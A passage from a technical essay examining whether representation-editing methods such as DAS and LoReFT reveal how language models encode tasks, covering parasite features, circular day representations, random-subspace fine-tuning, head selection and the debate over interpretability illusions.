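More recent work suggests that even linear maps can give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that DAS can combine two directions that are unrelated in the model's normal operation. One is a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some feature. The other is a steering direction, which changes the output when an experimenter pushes the state along it. A swap that combines the two makes the feature appear to control the output.

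Their thought experiment starts with a model that correctly uses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. They add one neuron, whose activation is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's behavior.

Suppose the first entry of a state is the new neuron and the second is the direction for grammatical number, where a positive value leads to "are". The base, "The man next to the counter", is (−1, −0.5), and the source, "The woman next to the counter", is (1, −0.5), so both should lead to "is". The source has a higher coordinate along the diagonal between the two entries only because of gender. If we swap that coordinate into the base, the swap spreads the difference over both entries, adding (1, 1) to the base and giving (0, 0.5). The second entry is now positive, so the model continues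 "The man next to the counter" with "are".

Without the swap, the model never uses the subject's gender to decide whether the verb is plural. The swap added that connection, so a researcher who saw this might wrongly conclude that the model was already using it.

The extra neuron is artificial, but real models often have directions that separate inputs by a feature irrelevant to the task. Sutter and colleagues report finding parasite features when testing trained models on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful to the model, even with linear maps or rotations.

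This weakens the evidence that intervention studies provide for the encoding view. *ReFT* calls DAS "highly expressive" and gives this as a reason to expect that subspace edits could control a model. But that expressiveness also makes a successful search less informative about what the model already encoded.

For LoReFT the problem is more basic, because its formula lets it read from one direction and write to another even if the model doesn't link the two. Suppose someone trained LoReFT on an invented grammar in which male subjects take "is" and female subjects take "are". In the model above, W could read the gender neuron and R could be the direction for number. The edited model would then apply the rule correctly to every sentence, including new ones, even though the original model had never used it.

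The encoding view is partly right here, since the edit works only because gender and number both have clean directions. But the edit's success isn't evidence that the model itself carries the information from one to the other, which is what people usually mean when they say a model encodes a task.

### Features that need more than one direction

Some features can't be represented along a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday.

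On an ideal circle, day k (from 0 to 6) would sit at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

and moving m days forward would mean rotating by an angle of 2πm/7. A rank-2 LoReFT edit can do this exactly. R picks out the plane of the circle, and W = QR, where Q is the two-by-two matrix for the rotation. The same edit then moves every day forward by m. A rank-1 edit at one layer can't, because it can move states only along one line, while the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Tuesday to Wednesday. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) gives a related proof that maps which treat each dimension separately can't produce a closed loop.

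So if a rank-2 edit could learn "one day later" and a rank-1 edit at the same layer couldn't, that would be a reasonable hint that the model uses a plane. But in general, the rank that works is a poor guide to the encoding, for two reasons.

- Many tasks don't need the circle. To make the model always answer "Friday", a rank-1 edit could simply push every state a long way in Friday's direction, and would succeed without revealing how the other six days are arranged.
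- Several small edits can add up to a larger one. A rank-1 edit with W = −R reflects the plane, and two reflections in different lines make a rotation. Rank-1 edits at two successive layers could therefore move every day forward, as long as the computation between them left the plane roughly intact.

Whether the circle counts as non-linear depends partly on the definition. Sutter and colleagues list it as evidence against purely linear encoding, along with a finding that language models represent numbers on a helix. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* classifies circular features as linear but multi-dimensional, because the plane containing the circle is a linear subspace. The second usage seems more helpful for understanding LoReFT, which can rewrite a plane as easily as a line. Under this usage, encodings that don't fit in separate subspaces of any size would still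 count as non-linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives the example of the "onion" representation, which appeared in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks are much simpler than a language model.

The helix may be an example of the second form of a number that the regression by Liang and colleagues could have missed. A straight-line fit would pick up movement along the helix's axis but not necessarily the turns around it. Pushing along the fitted direction could change the sums whether or not the fit picked up those turns.

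Even a neat shape may not mean what it appears to. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "early morning" shift a day's representation on the circle slightly towards the day before, which suggested the circle might track time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the points between two days on the circle stand for anything.

Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount. When they pushed the state halfway to the next or previous day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours, so the model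 does represent the time of day, but outside the circle.

They also moved the state steadily around the circle at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as though there were seven separate states. The same movement at layer 28, close to the output, gave a much smoother response. Learned edits can also write points between the days. If such an edit in a late layer gives a smooth response, that could be due to the short path to the output, and wouldn't show that the model treats those points as meaningful.

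These results cover a single concept with only seven values, so a continuous quantity such as color might behave differently. The group also cautions that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a state the model normally uses.

Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Feucht and colleagues that a model can arrange cyclic concepts in a circle without using the circle to compute the answer. According to the title of the Feucht paper, Llama uses base-10 addition instead. This conflicts with the earlier claim that Llama 3 8B uses its circles for sums with days and months, and a successful low-rank edit would do little to settle the disagreement. Rotating the plane so that Monday becomes Wednesday changes the day that the later layers receive. The answer to "two days after Monday" should then become Friday whether those layers rotate the circle again or add ordinary numbers.

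## Is the learned direction special to the task?

If a task occupies a meaningful subspace, editing a different subspace should work much less well. Retraining the edit from a new random start should find roughly the same subspace, and its directions should make sense when inspected. If the optimisation view is right, many subspaces will work, separate runs may settle on different ones, and the directions may look arbitrary. If the selection view is right, the direction has to be one that later layers respond to, but many directions could meet this condition, and they may reveal little about the content of the task.

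### What the LoReFT ablations compare

Besides the four versions of the edit compared earlier, Wu and colleagues trained two more on arithmetic. These are the average scores for all six in *ReFT*, with the standard deviation over three runs:

| Edit | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant: h + Rᵀb | 31.3 ± 0.5 | 39.5 ± 0.8 |
| Overwrite with a constant: h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | 37.1 ± 0.2 | 47.4 ± 0.6 |
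| No subtraction: h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | 42.9 ± 0.4 | 49.3 ± 0.4 |
| Not orthonormal: h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b − W₂h) | 42.4 ± 0.7 | 49.0 ± 0.6 |
| DiReFT: h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) | 40.6 ± 0.4 | 48.0 ± 1.2 |
| LoReFT: h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | 42.6 ± 0.5 | 49.6 ± 0.7 |

The last four versions have about the same number of parameters, and in all of them the edit depends on the hidden state. Dropping the subtraction or the orthonormal rows changed LoReFT's average by at most 0.6 points, about as much as it varies between runs. These results suggest but don't prove that the geometry of the subspace hardly matters.

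But at a given rank, these four formulas can produce exactly the same edits. The version without the subtraction becomes LoReFT if we replace its W with W − R. For the non-orthonormal version, we can write W₂ as MR, where R has orthonormal rows and M is an r by r matrix. Then

W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b − W₂h) = Rᵀ(W′h + b′)

with W′ = Mᵀ(W₁ − W₂) and b′ = Mᵀb. The same substitution works for DiReFT. So the experiment compares four ways of training one kind of edit, and in all of them gradient descent chose the subspace. The similar scores show that the choice of formula matters little. They can't show whether the choice of subspace does.

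DiReFT's lower score on the 7B model isn't good evidence that orthonormal rows help, either. Wu and colleagues tuned the two methods separately, so DiReFT used rank-16 edits at eight layers, whereas LoReFT used rank-8 edits at all 32.

The two formulas do differ for constant edits. Adding Rᵀb moves every hidden state by the same vector, whatever the rank of R. A rank-8 version trains 32,776 numbers at each layer of LLaMA-7B, but they determine only one vector of 4,096 numbers. Rank-8 overwriting sets the hidden state's coordinates along R's eight directions to the same values for every prompt, so the choice of R also determines which differences between prompts the edit erases.

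Overwriting beat adding by 5.8 points on the 7B model and 7.9 on the 13B model. The encoding view could explain this if the edit removed information that was causing errors in later layers, but the optimisation view predicts the same ranking because the overwriting edit has about eight times as many free parameters. A rank-1 overwriting edit would be a fairer comparison, since its direction and single value come to 4,096 free parameters, the same as an added vector, but the ablations don't include one.

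Making the written values depend on the hidden state added another 5.5 points on the 7B model but only 2.2 on the 13B model, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Constant overwriting writes the same values into every prompt, so it can't supply anything specific to the question. Its high score on the 13B model (47.4, against 49.6 for LoReFT) therefore fits the selection view fairly well.

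### Frozen random directions

A more direct test would be to draw R at random, freeze it, and train only W and b, which determine the values the edit writes into the subspace. If LoReFT did about as well this way, its learned subspaces could hardly be special. The ablations in *ReFT* don't include this test, so the closest evidence comes from methods that change the model's weights.

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2023), in *VeRA*, started from LoRA, but filled its two matrices, A and B, with random numbers, froze them, and used the same pair at every layer. For an input x, the update is

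Λ_b B Λ_d A x

where Λ_b and Λ_d are diagonal matrices, which simply multiply each entry of a vector by its own scaling factor. Training adjusts only these factors. Λ_d has one for each of the r random directions in A, and Λ_b has one for each entry of the output.

| Test | Model | VeRA | LoRA | Numbers trained, VeRA | Numbers trained, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, average of 6 | RoBERTa-base | 85.2 | 86.6 | 43,000 | 300,000 |
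| GLUE, average of 6 | RoBERTa-large | 87.8 | 87.8 | 61,000 | 800,000 |
| MT-Bench | LLaMA-7B | 4.77 | 5.03 | 1.6 million | 159.9 million |
| MT-Bench | LLaMA-13B | 5.22 | 5.31 | 2.4 million | 250.3 million |
| MT-Bench | Llama 2 7B | 5.08 | 5.19 | 1.6 million | 159.9 million |
| MT-Bench | Llama 2 13B | 5.93 | 5.77 | 2.4 million | 250.3 million |

VeRA achieved nearly all of LoRA's gain for LLaMA-13B on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks replies out of 10 and the model scored 2.61 without fine-tuning. The choice of random numbers didn't seem to matter much. When Kopiczko and colleagues drew new matrices for every layer instead of sharing one pair across layers, scores on four GLUE tasks stayed the same or rose by up to 0.7 points.

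Some kinds of random matrix did fail. RoBERTa-large scored 82.6% on RTE when the entries of A were drawn from a normal distribution, but 53.1% when they were drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1. RTE has two possible answers, so the second score is close to guessing. The uniform entries are all positive, so the rows of A point in broadly similar directions (their average cosine is about 0.75), which may be why they were less useful. The size of the entries could also be responsible.

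*ReFT* compares LoReFT with VeRA on the same six GLUE tasks. VeRA scored higher on RoBERTa-base (85.2 against 83.6), and LoReFT scored higher on RoBERTa-large (88.0 against 87.8). LoReFT's learned subspaces therefore had no clear advantage over VeRA's scaled random matrices, though VeRA trained about twice as many parameters on the smaller model. Wu and colleagues object that VeRA's code picks the best training epoch using the same scores it reports, which may inflate its results.

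VeRA's random subspaces are very large, however. On RoBERTa-base, it used 1,024 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, so they span the whole space and training can scale each direction. On RoBERTa-large, it used 256 directions in a 1,024-dimensional space. Training the output factors in Λ_b can also change the subspace that the update writes to. LoReFT with a frozen random R would have far fewer directions and could not change its subspace.

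To see how much less, suppose that the later layers respond to movement along some direction u. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains, on average, a share k/d of the squared length of u. With 256 dimensions out of 1,024, that share is a quarter, so an edit confined to the subspace has to be about twice as long as an edit along u itself to move the state equally far along u. With eight dimensions out of 4,096, the share is 0.2% and the edit has to be about 23 times as long, with nearly all of the movement orthogonal to u.

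If the missing LoReFT experiment showed that editing eight random directions works, that would be strong evidence against a special subspace. But a failure might only mean that eight directions are too few, so the experimenter would need to try larger random subspaces before drawing any conclusion about meaning.

Kopiczko and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned models in much smaller random subspaces. They trained a short list of numbers and used a frozen random projection to turn it into an update to a model's weights. For RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, training 896 numbers was enough to reach 90% of the score from full fine-tuning.

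It would be easy to read this as showing that the task occupies a small subspace of the weights, but the random projection makes that unlikely. A random line through a room will almost certainly miss any particular thread hanging in it, but if we extend the line far enough it will almost certainly hit a given wall. In general, a random flat slice of k dimensions should meet a flat set of m dimensions, in a space of D dimensions, only if

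k + m ≥ D

If 896 random dimensions are enough, the set of good solutions must extend in nearly all of the 125 million dimensions. Adapting the model takes few numbers because there are so many solutions, and a random slice usually contains one of them. (Real solution sets are curved, so this is only a rough guide, and 90% of the full score is a generous threshold on tasks where guessing already earns half marks.)

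The same reasoning could apply to hidden states. We can't tell from LoReFT's small number of parameters whether it found one of a few good subspaces or one of very many.

### Would another run find the same subspace?

Wu and colleagues repeated each of their main experiments with two to five random seeds. *ReFT* gives the average scores but doesn't compare the subspaces that different runs found, even though the comparison would be easy. If U and V are the R matrices from two runs at the same layer, their overlap is

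‖UVᵀ‖² / r

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular, and about r/d if they are unrelated. For rank-8 edits to LLaMA-7B, r/d is 0.002, so even an overlap of 0.1 would be some 50 times what we would expect by chance.

Low overlap between the subspaces learned in different training runs would count against the idea that each task has one natural subspace. Kuratov's group found something similar when they compressed a passage of text into a vector. Training from different starting points gave vectors that were far apart but reproduced the same passage. However, that was a memorization test, and adapting a model to a real task might give more consistent results.

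A high overlap would be hard to interpret, because training can favor certain directions whatever the task. In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) measured this for weight updates. They calculated how much of each update lay in the 50 directions along which a layer's inputs vary most, and compared that share with the share for a randomly oriented update. Across 14 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, the share was on average 2.08 times the random one for updates to the query and key matrices, which an attention layer uses to compute how much weight each token gives to others.

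They then trained copies of Pythia-410M in three ways from the same checkpoint:

| Training | Share in the 50 main input directions, relative to random |
|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on Wikipedia text | 6.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.5 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 3.7 |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. All three updates leaned towards the same directions, although their objectives were quite different. But the main directions came from the same Wikipedia text that one copy trained on, which probably inflates the first figure, and the preference training didn't reliably teach the model which answers were better.

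The form of the gradient explains this. When a weight matrix multiplies an input vector a, each token contributes δaᵀ to the matrix's gradient, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Every row of the matrix's gradient is therefore a linear combination of input vectors. These vectors depend on the model and the text, while the objective affects only δ.

Ruscio and Thompson checked this by pairing each δ with the input from a different token, which breaks the link between the input and the desired response. The raw gradient still aligned with the main input directions about as strongly as before. The ratio went from 10.0 to 9.8 for continued pretraining, and from 7.6 to 7.9 for both kinds of fine-tuning. So this part of an update's direction comes from the inputs and would appear even with a meaningless training signal.

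But in a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, twice the random share is only 2.4% of the update's squared size, and the other 97.6% could be specific to the task.

Although Ruscio and Thompson studied weights, their algebra carries over to representation fine-tuning. For DiReFT, each edited token contributes

W₂δhᵀ to the gradient of W₁

(W₁h + b)δᵀ to the gradient of W₂

where δ now describes how the loss responds to the edited state. The rows of W₁, which determine what the edit reads, move along combinations of hidden states. Two tasks with similar prompts could therefore produce similar W₁ matrices simply because they share those hidden states. The rows of W₂, which determine where the edit writes, move along combinations of the gradients δ, so they are more likely to reflect the task. LoReFT's R has both jobs, and its gradient mixes the two kinds of term.

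A comparison across seeds would therefore need runs on other tasks with similar prompts. If two arithmetic runs had an overlap of 0.3, for example, and an arithmetic run and a commonsense run had the same overlap, the shared part would probably have nothing to do with arithmetic.

### Choosing where to edit

Picking an attention head to edit also picks a subspace. Each head in Llama 2 7B outputs 128 numbers, which a fixed matrix converts into a change to the residual stream. Adding a vector to one head's output can therefore move the residual stream only within the 128-dimensional subspace that the head already uses.

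*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) tested how much the choice of heads matters. The method first trains scaling factors for every head's outputs, with a penalty that keeps most factors small, and selects the heads with the largest factors. It then discards the factors and trains one constant vector for each selected head.

They used this method to select 3% of the heads in each of three models and compared them with other sets of the same size, training new vectors each time. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, MQuAKE asks the model to reason from an invented fact, and CLUTRR asks about family relationships. These are averages over Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, calculated from the reported scores:

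| Heads edited | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 22.5 | 63.2 | 38.5 |
| Random heads | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
| Heads where a probe works best | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Heads with the largest trained factors | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |

The best method for selecting heads raised the average by 34.9 points, and selecting them at random raised it by 30.9, nearly 90% as much. On CLUTRR, the selection method made almost no difference.

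The choice of heads did matter on the other two tasks, TruthfulQA and MQuAKE. Yin and colleagues showed that this effect is specific to the task by training vectors for one task on the heads selected for another. Both tasks did significantly worse with another task's heads in all three models. The drop on TruthfulQA was as large as ten points, and in Llama 2 13B another task's heads could be worse than random ones. If the method picked heads that are useful for every task, another task's heads should have beaten random ones.

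The probe results are some of the better evidence for the encoding view. The probe looks for heads whose outputs distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and editing these heads beat editing random ones by more than four points on both TruthfulQA and MQuAKE. Heads whose outputs make information easy to read therefore seem to be moderately good places to edit. On CLUTRR, however, editing the probe's heads did slightly worse than editing random ones, and on every task, choosing heads by training worked a little better than using the probe.

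Heads with large trained factors are those where rescaling the output reduces the loss. This could happen because the head carries relevant information or because later layers are sensitive to its output, so these heads aren't necessarily where the model stores information about the task.

Yin and colleagues also compared their method with ReFT, using at most 500 training examples per task. In Llama 2 7B, their method used constant vectors at a tenth of the attention heads and averaged 74.1 with 12,000 trained parameters, while ReFT averaged 70.5 with 2.1 million. Their method also scored higher in the other two models. Being able to learn any subspace by gradient descent apparently gave ReFT no advantage here, though ReFT may need more data or more careful tuning than it got.

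Ruscio and Thompson tested whether it matters which weights are trained. They applied LoRA to one group of matrices at a time, keeping the number of parameters the same, and measured how far the loss fell on new examples. Training every group together reduced it by 0.248 nats (the unit for logarithms to base e). Training only the matrices that write to the residual stream reduced it by 0.244, and training only the value matrices and the input matrices of the feed-forward layers reduced it by 0.250. Training only the query and key matrices still reduced it by 0.205, or 83% of the reduction from training every group. Evidently, training can also work by changing weights other than the ones it changes when every matrix is trainable.

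The layer choices in *ReFT* don't point to a special location either. Editing every layer worked best for reasoning. For instruction-following, Wu and colleagues chose layers 3, 9, 18 and 24, which are spread through most of the network, though the only alternatives they tried were subsets of those four. They recommend starting with all layers and removing some if the parameter count must be reduced.

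### Reading the learned directions

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, studied what changes inside a model during ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, rather than ReFT. Chopra trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on language inference, GSM8K word problems, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. For each copy, Chopra recorded how the hidden states had changed on held-out examples, subtracted the average change, and looked for the direction that accounted for most of the remaining variation.

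| Task | Share of variation in the main direction, layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 68.0% | 17.2% |
| Tool calling | 74.8% | 17.7% |
| Language inference | 78.7% | 32.6% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 89.3% | 20.3% |

A single direction therefore dominated the change in the early layer. This looks like the sort of simple structure that the encoding view predicts, and the next step was to find out what the direction meant.

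Chopra used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of 262,144. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature and has a short description, such as "legal disclaimers" or "markdown lists". Chopra had a language model sort the features closest to the main direction into seven categories, including "Collateral" for features unrelated to anything an assistant does.

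Collateral features were the largest group overall. For word problems, they made up five of the ten closest features at layer 7 and seven of ten at layer 22. None of the ten at layer 7 and only one at layer 22 involved reasoning. Chopra concludes that the main axis of the change points mostly towards incidental features rather than the skill the training is meant to teach.

The conclusion holds at layer 22, where Collateral led on all four tasks. It is too strong for layer 7, where Collateral tied with features for formatting on two tasks and came behind reasoning on refusing harmful requests.

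There are also reasons to doubt the categories. The language model had instructions to choose Collateral whenever a feature seemed unrelated to an assistant's abilities, and Chopra doesn't report how common Collateral features are in the whole dictionary. If half of all features would get that label, we would expect to find about five out of ten near the main direction by chance. The Collateral share can also depend on the size of the dictionary. In a related test, Chopra pushed hidden states along the most disruptive directions and counted the features that switched on or off. For tool calling at layer 22, the Collateral share was 42.5% with a dictionary of 16,384 features and 12.0% with one of 262,144.

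Ruscio and Thompson's results suggest another explanation. If weight updates lean towards the directions in which inputs already vary most, the hidden states may also change most in those directions, whatever the task. The main direction would then reveal little about the skill, which might lie in smaller changes. Neither paper tests this.

Chopra's method would need changes before anyone could use it on ReFT. It subtracts the average change, which removes anything that fine-tuning adds equally to every token, so it would remove an edit that adds a constant vector. Finding that the change is concentrated in one direction would also be uninformative, because a rank-1 edit is designed to change the state along a single direction at its own layer.

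With LoReFT, it might seem easier to take each row of R and look up the nearest feature. But for ranks above 1, the individual rows are arbitrary. If Q is any r by r rotation, then replacing R, W and b with QR, QW and Qb gives

(QR)ᵀ(QWh + Qb − QRh) = Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The edit is the same, but every row of R may now point in a different direction. Only the subspace as a whole could have a meaning, so a fair reading would have to look for features that lie almost entirely inside it.

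Another common way to read a direction is to project it onto the model's vocabulary and list the words that it makes more likely. This can also mislead, so a plausible list is only a hypothesis about what the direction does. *Prompt Waywardness* showed that the words nearest to a trained prompt can describe an unrelated task. Todd's group found that a vector rebuilt from a function vector's top 100 words had almost none of the original's effect on capitalization.

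Ruscio and Thompson tested such a hypothesis, although their direction came from the model's existing weights rather than from fine-tuning. They found the direction by averaging the vectors that the model uses to score a set of target words, such as the names of capitals. They then halved the component along this direction in everything that the attention and feed-forward layers write to the residual stream. If the direction means what it appears to, the target words should become less likely.

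In Pythia-410M, their log-probability fell by 3.8 to 4.1 nats, which divides the probability by about 45 to 60. Random changes of the same size lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.03 nats on average. The edit also affected unrelated text, raising the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 31 to 65%, and it had almost no effect on one of the larger models, a version of OLMo 2. Still, the comparison with random changes makes this much better evidence than a list of words.

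These random directions did almost nothing, whereas VeRA's random directions adapted a model about as well as LoRA. Training explains the difference, because one random direction is unlikely to do anything useful by itself, but gradient descent can combine hundreds of them into a useful update. So the choice of direction can matter a great deal when an experimenter picks it by hand, but very little when training can adjust how the model uses the directions it starts with.

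AxBench comes closest to a tested interpretation of trained vectors, since each vector starts with an assigned concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The experiment in *ReFT* that combined German with instruction-following was similar, because the training data determined what each half of the subspace was for. In both cases, we know what the learned directions do because someone trained them to do it. The model could still use a completely different direction when it mentions the bridge on its own. Yin and colleagues say that some of their learned vectors might also carry task-specific concepts, but they support this only with examples.

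## Does the edit work through the model's own computation?

In *ReFT*, Zhengxuan Wu's group left open why the method works, but suggested that its power may come from creating new causal pathways in the model or changing the strength of existing ones. A causal pathway is a chain of steps by which something inside the network affects its output. If an edit strengthens a pathway that the model already uses for a task, then the place where the edit works tells us something about how the model does the task. If the edit opens a pathway that the model never uses, its success only shows what we can make the network do. (Hot-wiring a car shows that joining two wires will start the engine, but the owner uses a key.)

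An edit could produce the same benchmark score whether or not it works through the model's own computation. Most of the evidence on the difference concerns DAS, which inserts values from real inputs, so experimenters can compare its effect with the effect of those inputs alone. Applying the results to ReFT requires a further inference.

### A direction that the network never uses

The gender neuron in *Parasite Features* has a simpler predecessor. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a network that takes a number x, computes the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs

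y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output therefore always equals the input. The three hidden numbers have different roles:

- h₁ is disconnected. It varies with the input, but its weight is 0, so it can't affect the output.
- h₂ is dormant. It could affect the output strongly, but it is 0 for every input.
- h₃ carries the input to the output.

A base input of 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Replacing the base's h₃ with the source's gives (1, 0, 5) and changes the output from 1 to 5. Replacing only h₁ or only h₂ leaves the output at 1.

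Now suppose we swap along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂, R = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0):

1. The base's coordinate along R is 1/√2 and the source's is 5/√2, so the difference is 4/√2.
2. Multiplying R by this difference gives a change of (2, 2, 0).
3. The edited state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

This has the same effect as swapping h₃, even though h₃ hasn't changed. The inputs differ in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and the swap turned half of that difference into a change in h₂, which does. On ordinary inputs h₂ is always 0, so the network never produces its answer this way.

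We can't tell the two directions apart by training, since both give the right output on every pair. Testing on new inputs doesn't help either, because the diagonal swap works for any two numbers.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this pattern in GPT-2 Small, using the name task from the discussion of non-linear maps, where the model should finish a sentence with whichever of two names hasn't been repeated. Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to find the other name and copy it. The feed-forward computation in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute very little.

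The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name order in the 3,072 internal activations of that feed-forward layer and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped the values along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, aiming to make the model prefer the repeated name. They measured how much each swap reduced the logit difference, which is the log odds of the correct name over the repeated one. A reduction of more than 100% means the model prefers the repeated name on average.

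| What they swapped | Feed-forward layer: reduction | Feed-forward layer: answers flipped | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole feed-forward activation made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, but swapping just one direction within it removed almost half of the model's preference for that name. The layer's output matrix maps 3,072 activations to only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the residual stream. Removing the part of the learned direction in those dimensions reduced its effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. For the direction learned in the residual stream, removing the part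 that does not affect the three main name-copying heads made little difference.

Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. Enlarging the subspace from one dimension to 100 didn't remove the problem either. The reduction in the feed-forward layer rose to 62%, and the pattern was much the same.

In the most convincing check, the researchers trained a direction inside a feed-forward layer with random weights and added the change it produced to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference more than the direction in the real layer had. A random layer has learned nothing about the order of names, so the success of a swap there must depend on where the layer is, not on what it has learned.

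However, the new pathway isn't entirely separate from the old one. After the swap, the feed-forward layer moves the residual stream along the direction that the name-copying heads already use, so only the start of the pathway is new. An edit like this can show what later layers respond to but mislead us about what the model computed where we made the edit.

The paper's second case is closer to fine-tuning. ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues, changes a fact by making a rank-1 update to one weight matrix. For example, it can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Hase and colleagues had found that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, an intervention along a single direction in the activations closely matches ROME's edits. The intervention lost almost all of its effect when they removed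 its disconnected part.

They note that fact editing is supposed to change the model, so an edit can acceptably open a dormant pathway, but it is a mistake to conclude from such an edit that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. Likewise, a new pathway in ReFT would be a problem for the encoding view but not for anyone who just wants an efficient way to adapt a model.

### The dispute over "illusions"

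Makelov and colleagues called these results an interpretability illusion. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Wu also led the work on ReFT, and Geiger led the work on DAS.

Their main technical objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. In the three-number network, h₃ carries the signal, and its direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so h₃ loses 80% of its effect and looks illusory under the test.

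This result depends on using a vector shorter than length one. A swap along a one-dimensional subspace normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example it removes the illusion.

Even with rescaling, the test can't distinguish the dormant pathway from the ordinary one in this network. The output depends on the hidden state only through the direction (0, 2, 1), so removing the disconnected part of any vector leaves a multiple of that direction. The diagonal direction between h₁ and h₂ therefore also recovers its full effect after rescaling. The case for a dormant pathway in GPT-2 is stronger because it also relies on the whole-layer swap and the random weights.

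Wu and colleagues also argue that these situations are normal. A network's states vary along some directions and the next layer ignores others, but there is no reason for the two sets to be perpendicular. Most directions, including good ones, will therefore have a disconnected part.

They also object to the experiments. The learned direction in the feed-forward layer flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In their own run, they got about the same result there and about 70% in the residual stream. They warn that the logit difference can exaggerate small effects. If the probability of the correct name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025 and that of the other name rose from 0.495 to 0.4975, the logit difference would halve but the model's answer would stay the same.

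That warning is fair in general but less relevant here. GPT-2 starts with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favor of the correct name, and a 46.7% reduction in that difference would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. This is a large effect for one component, especially one whose total contribution was slightly in the opposite direction. Still, this direction wouldn't have misled a researcher who only trusted DAS directions that flip most answers.

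The criticism of the DAS experiments on facts is stronger. They trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction may just make the model return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues say they wouldn't endorse this design.

Both sides accept that a swap can change the output through activity absent from ordinary runs. They disagree about whether this counts as a discovery about the model. Makelov and colleagues think an explanation should describe how the model does the task when nobody intervenes. Wu and colleagues think the response to an intervention is also a fact about the network, and they would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

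Makelov and colleagues admit another possible description of the feed-forward result, in which the layer contains two meaningful directions whose effects cancel out and the swap disturbs only one of them. In the three-number network, we can rotate the axes so that the diagonal direction takes over the role of h₃. But they expect to find a direction like this in almost every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a model. It would be surprising if all those layers contained useful signals that happened to cancel, and the random-weights result makes this even less plausible.

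The encoding view is about how models hold information in ordinary runs. An edit that relies on latent structure therefore wouldn't show that the model encodes the task in that structure, even if Wu and colleagues are right that such structure is worth discovering.

### How a part can have more effect than the whole

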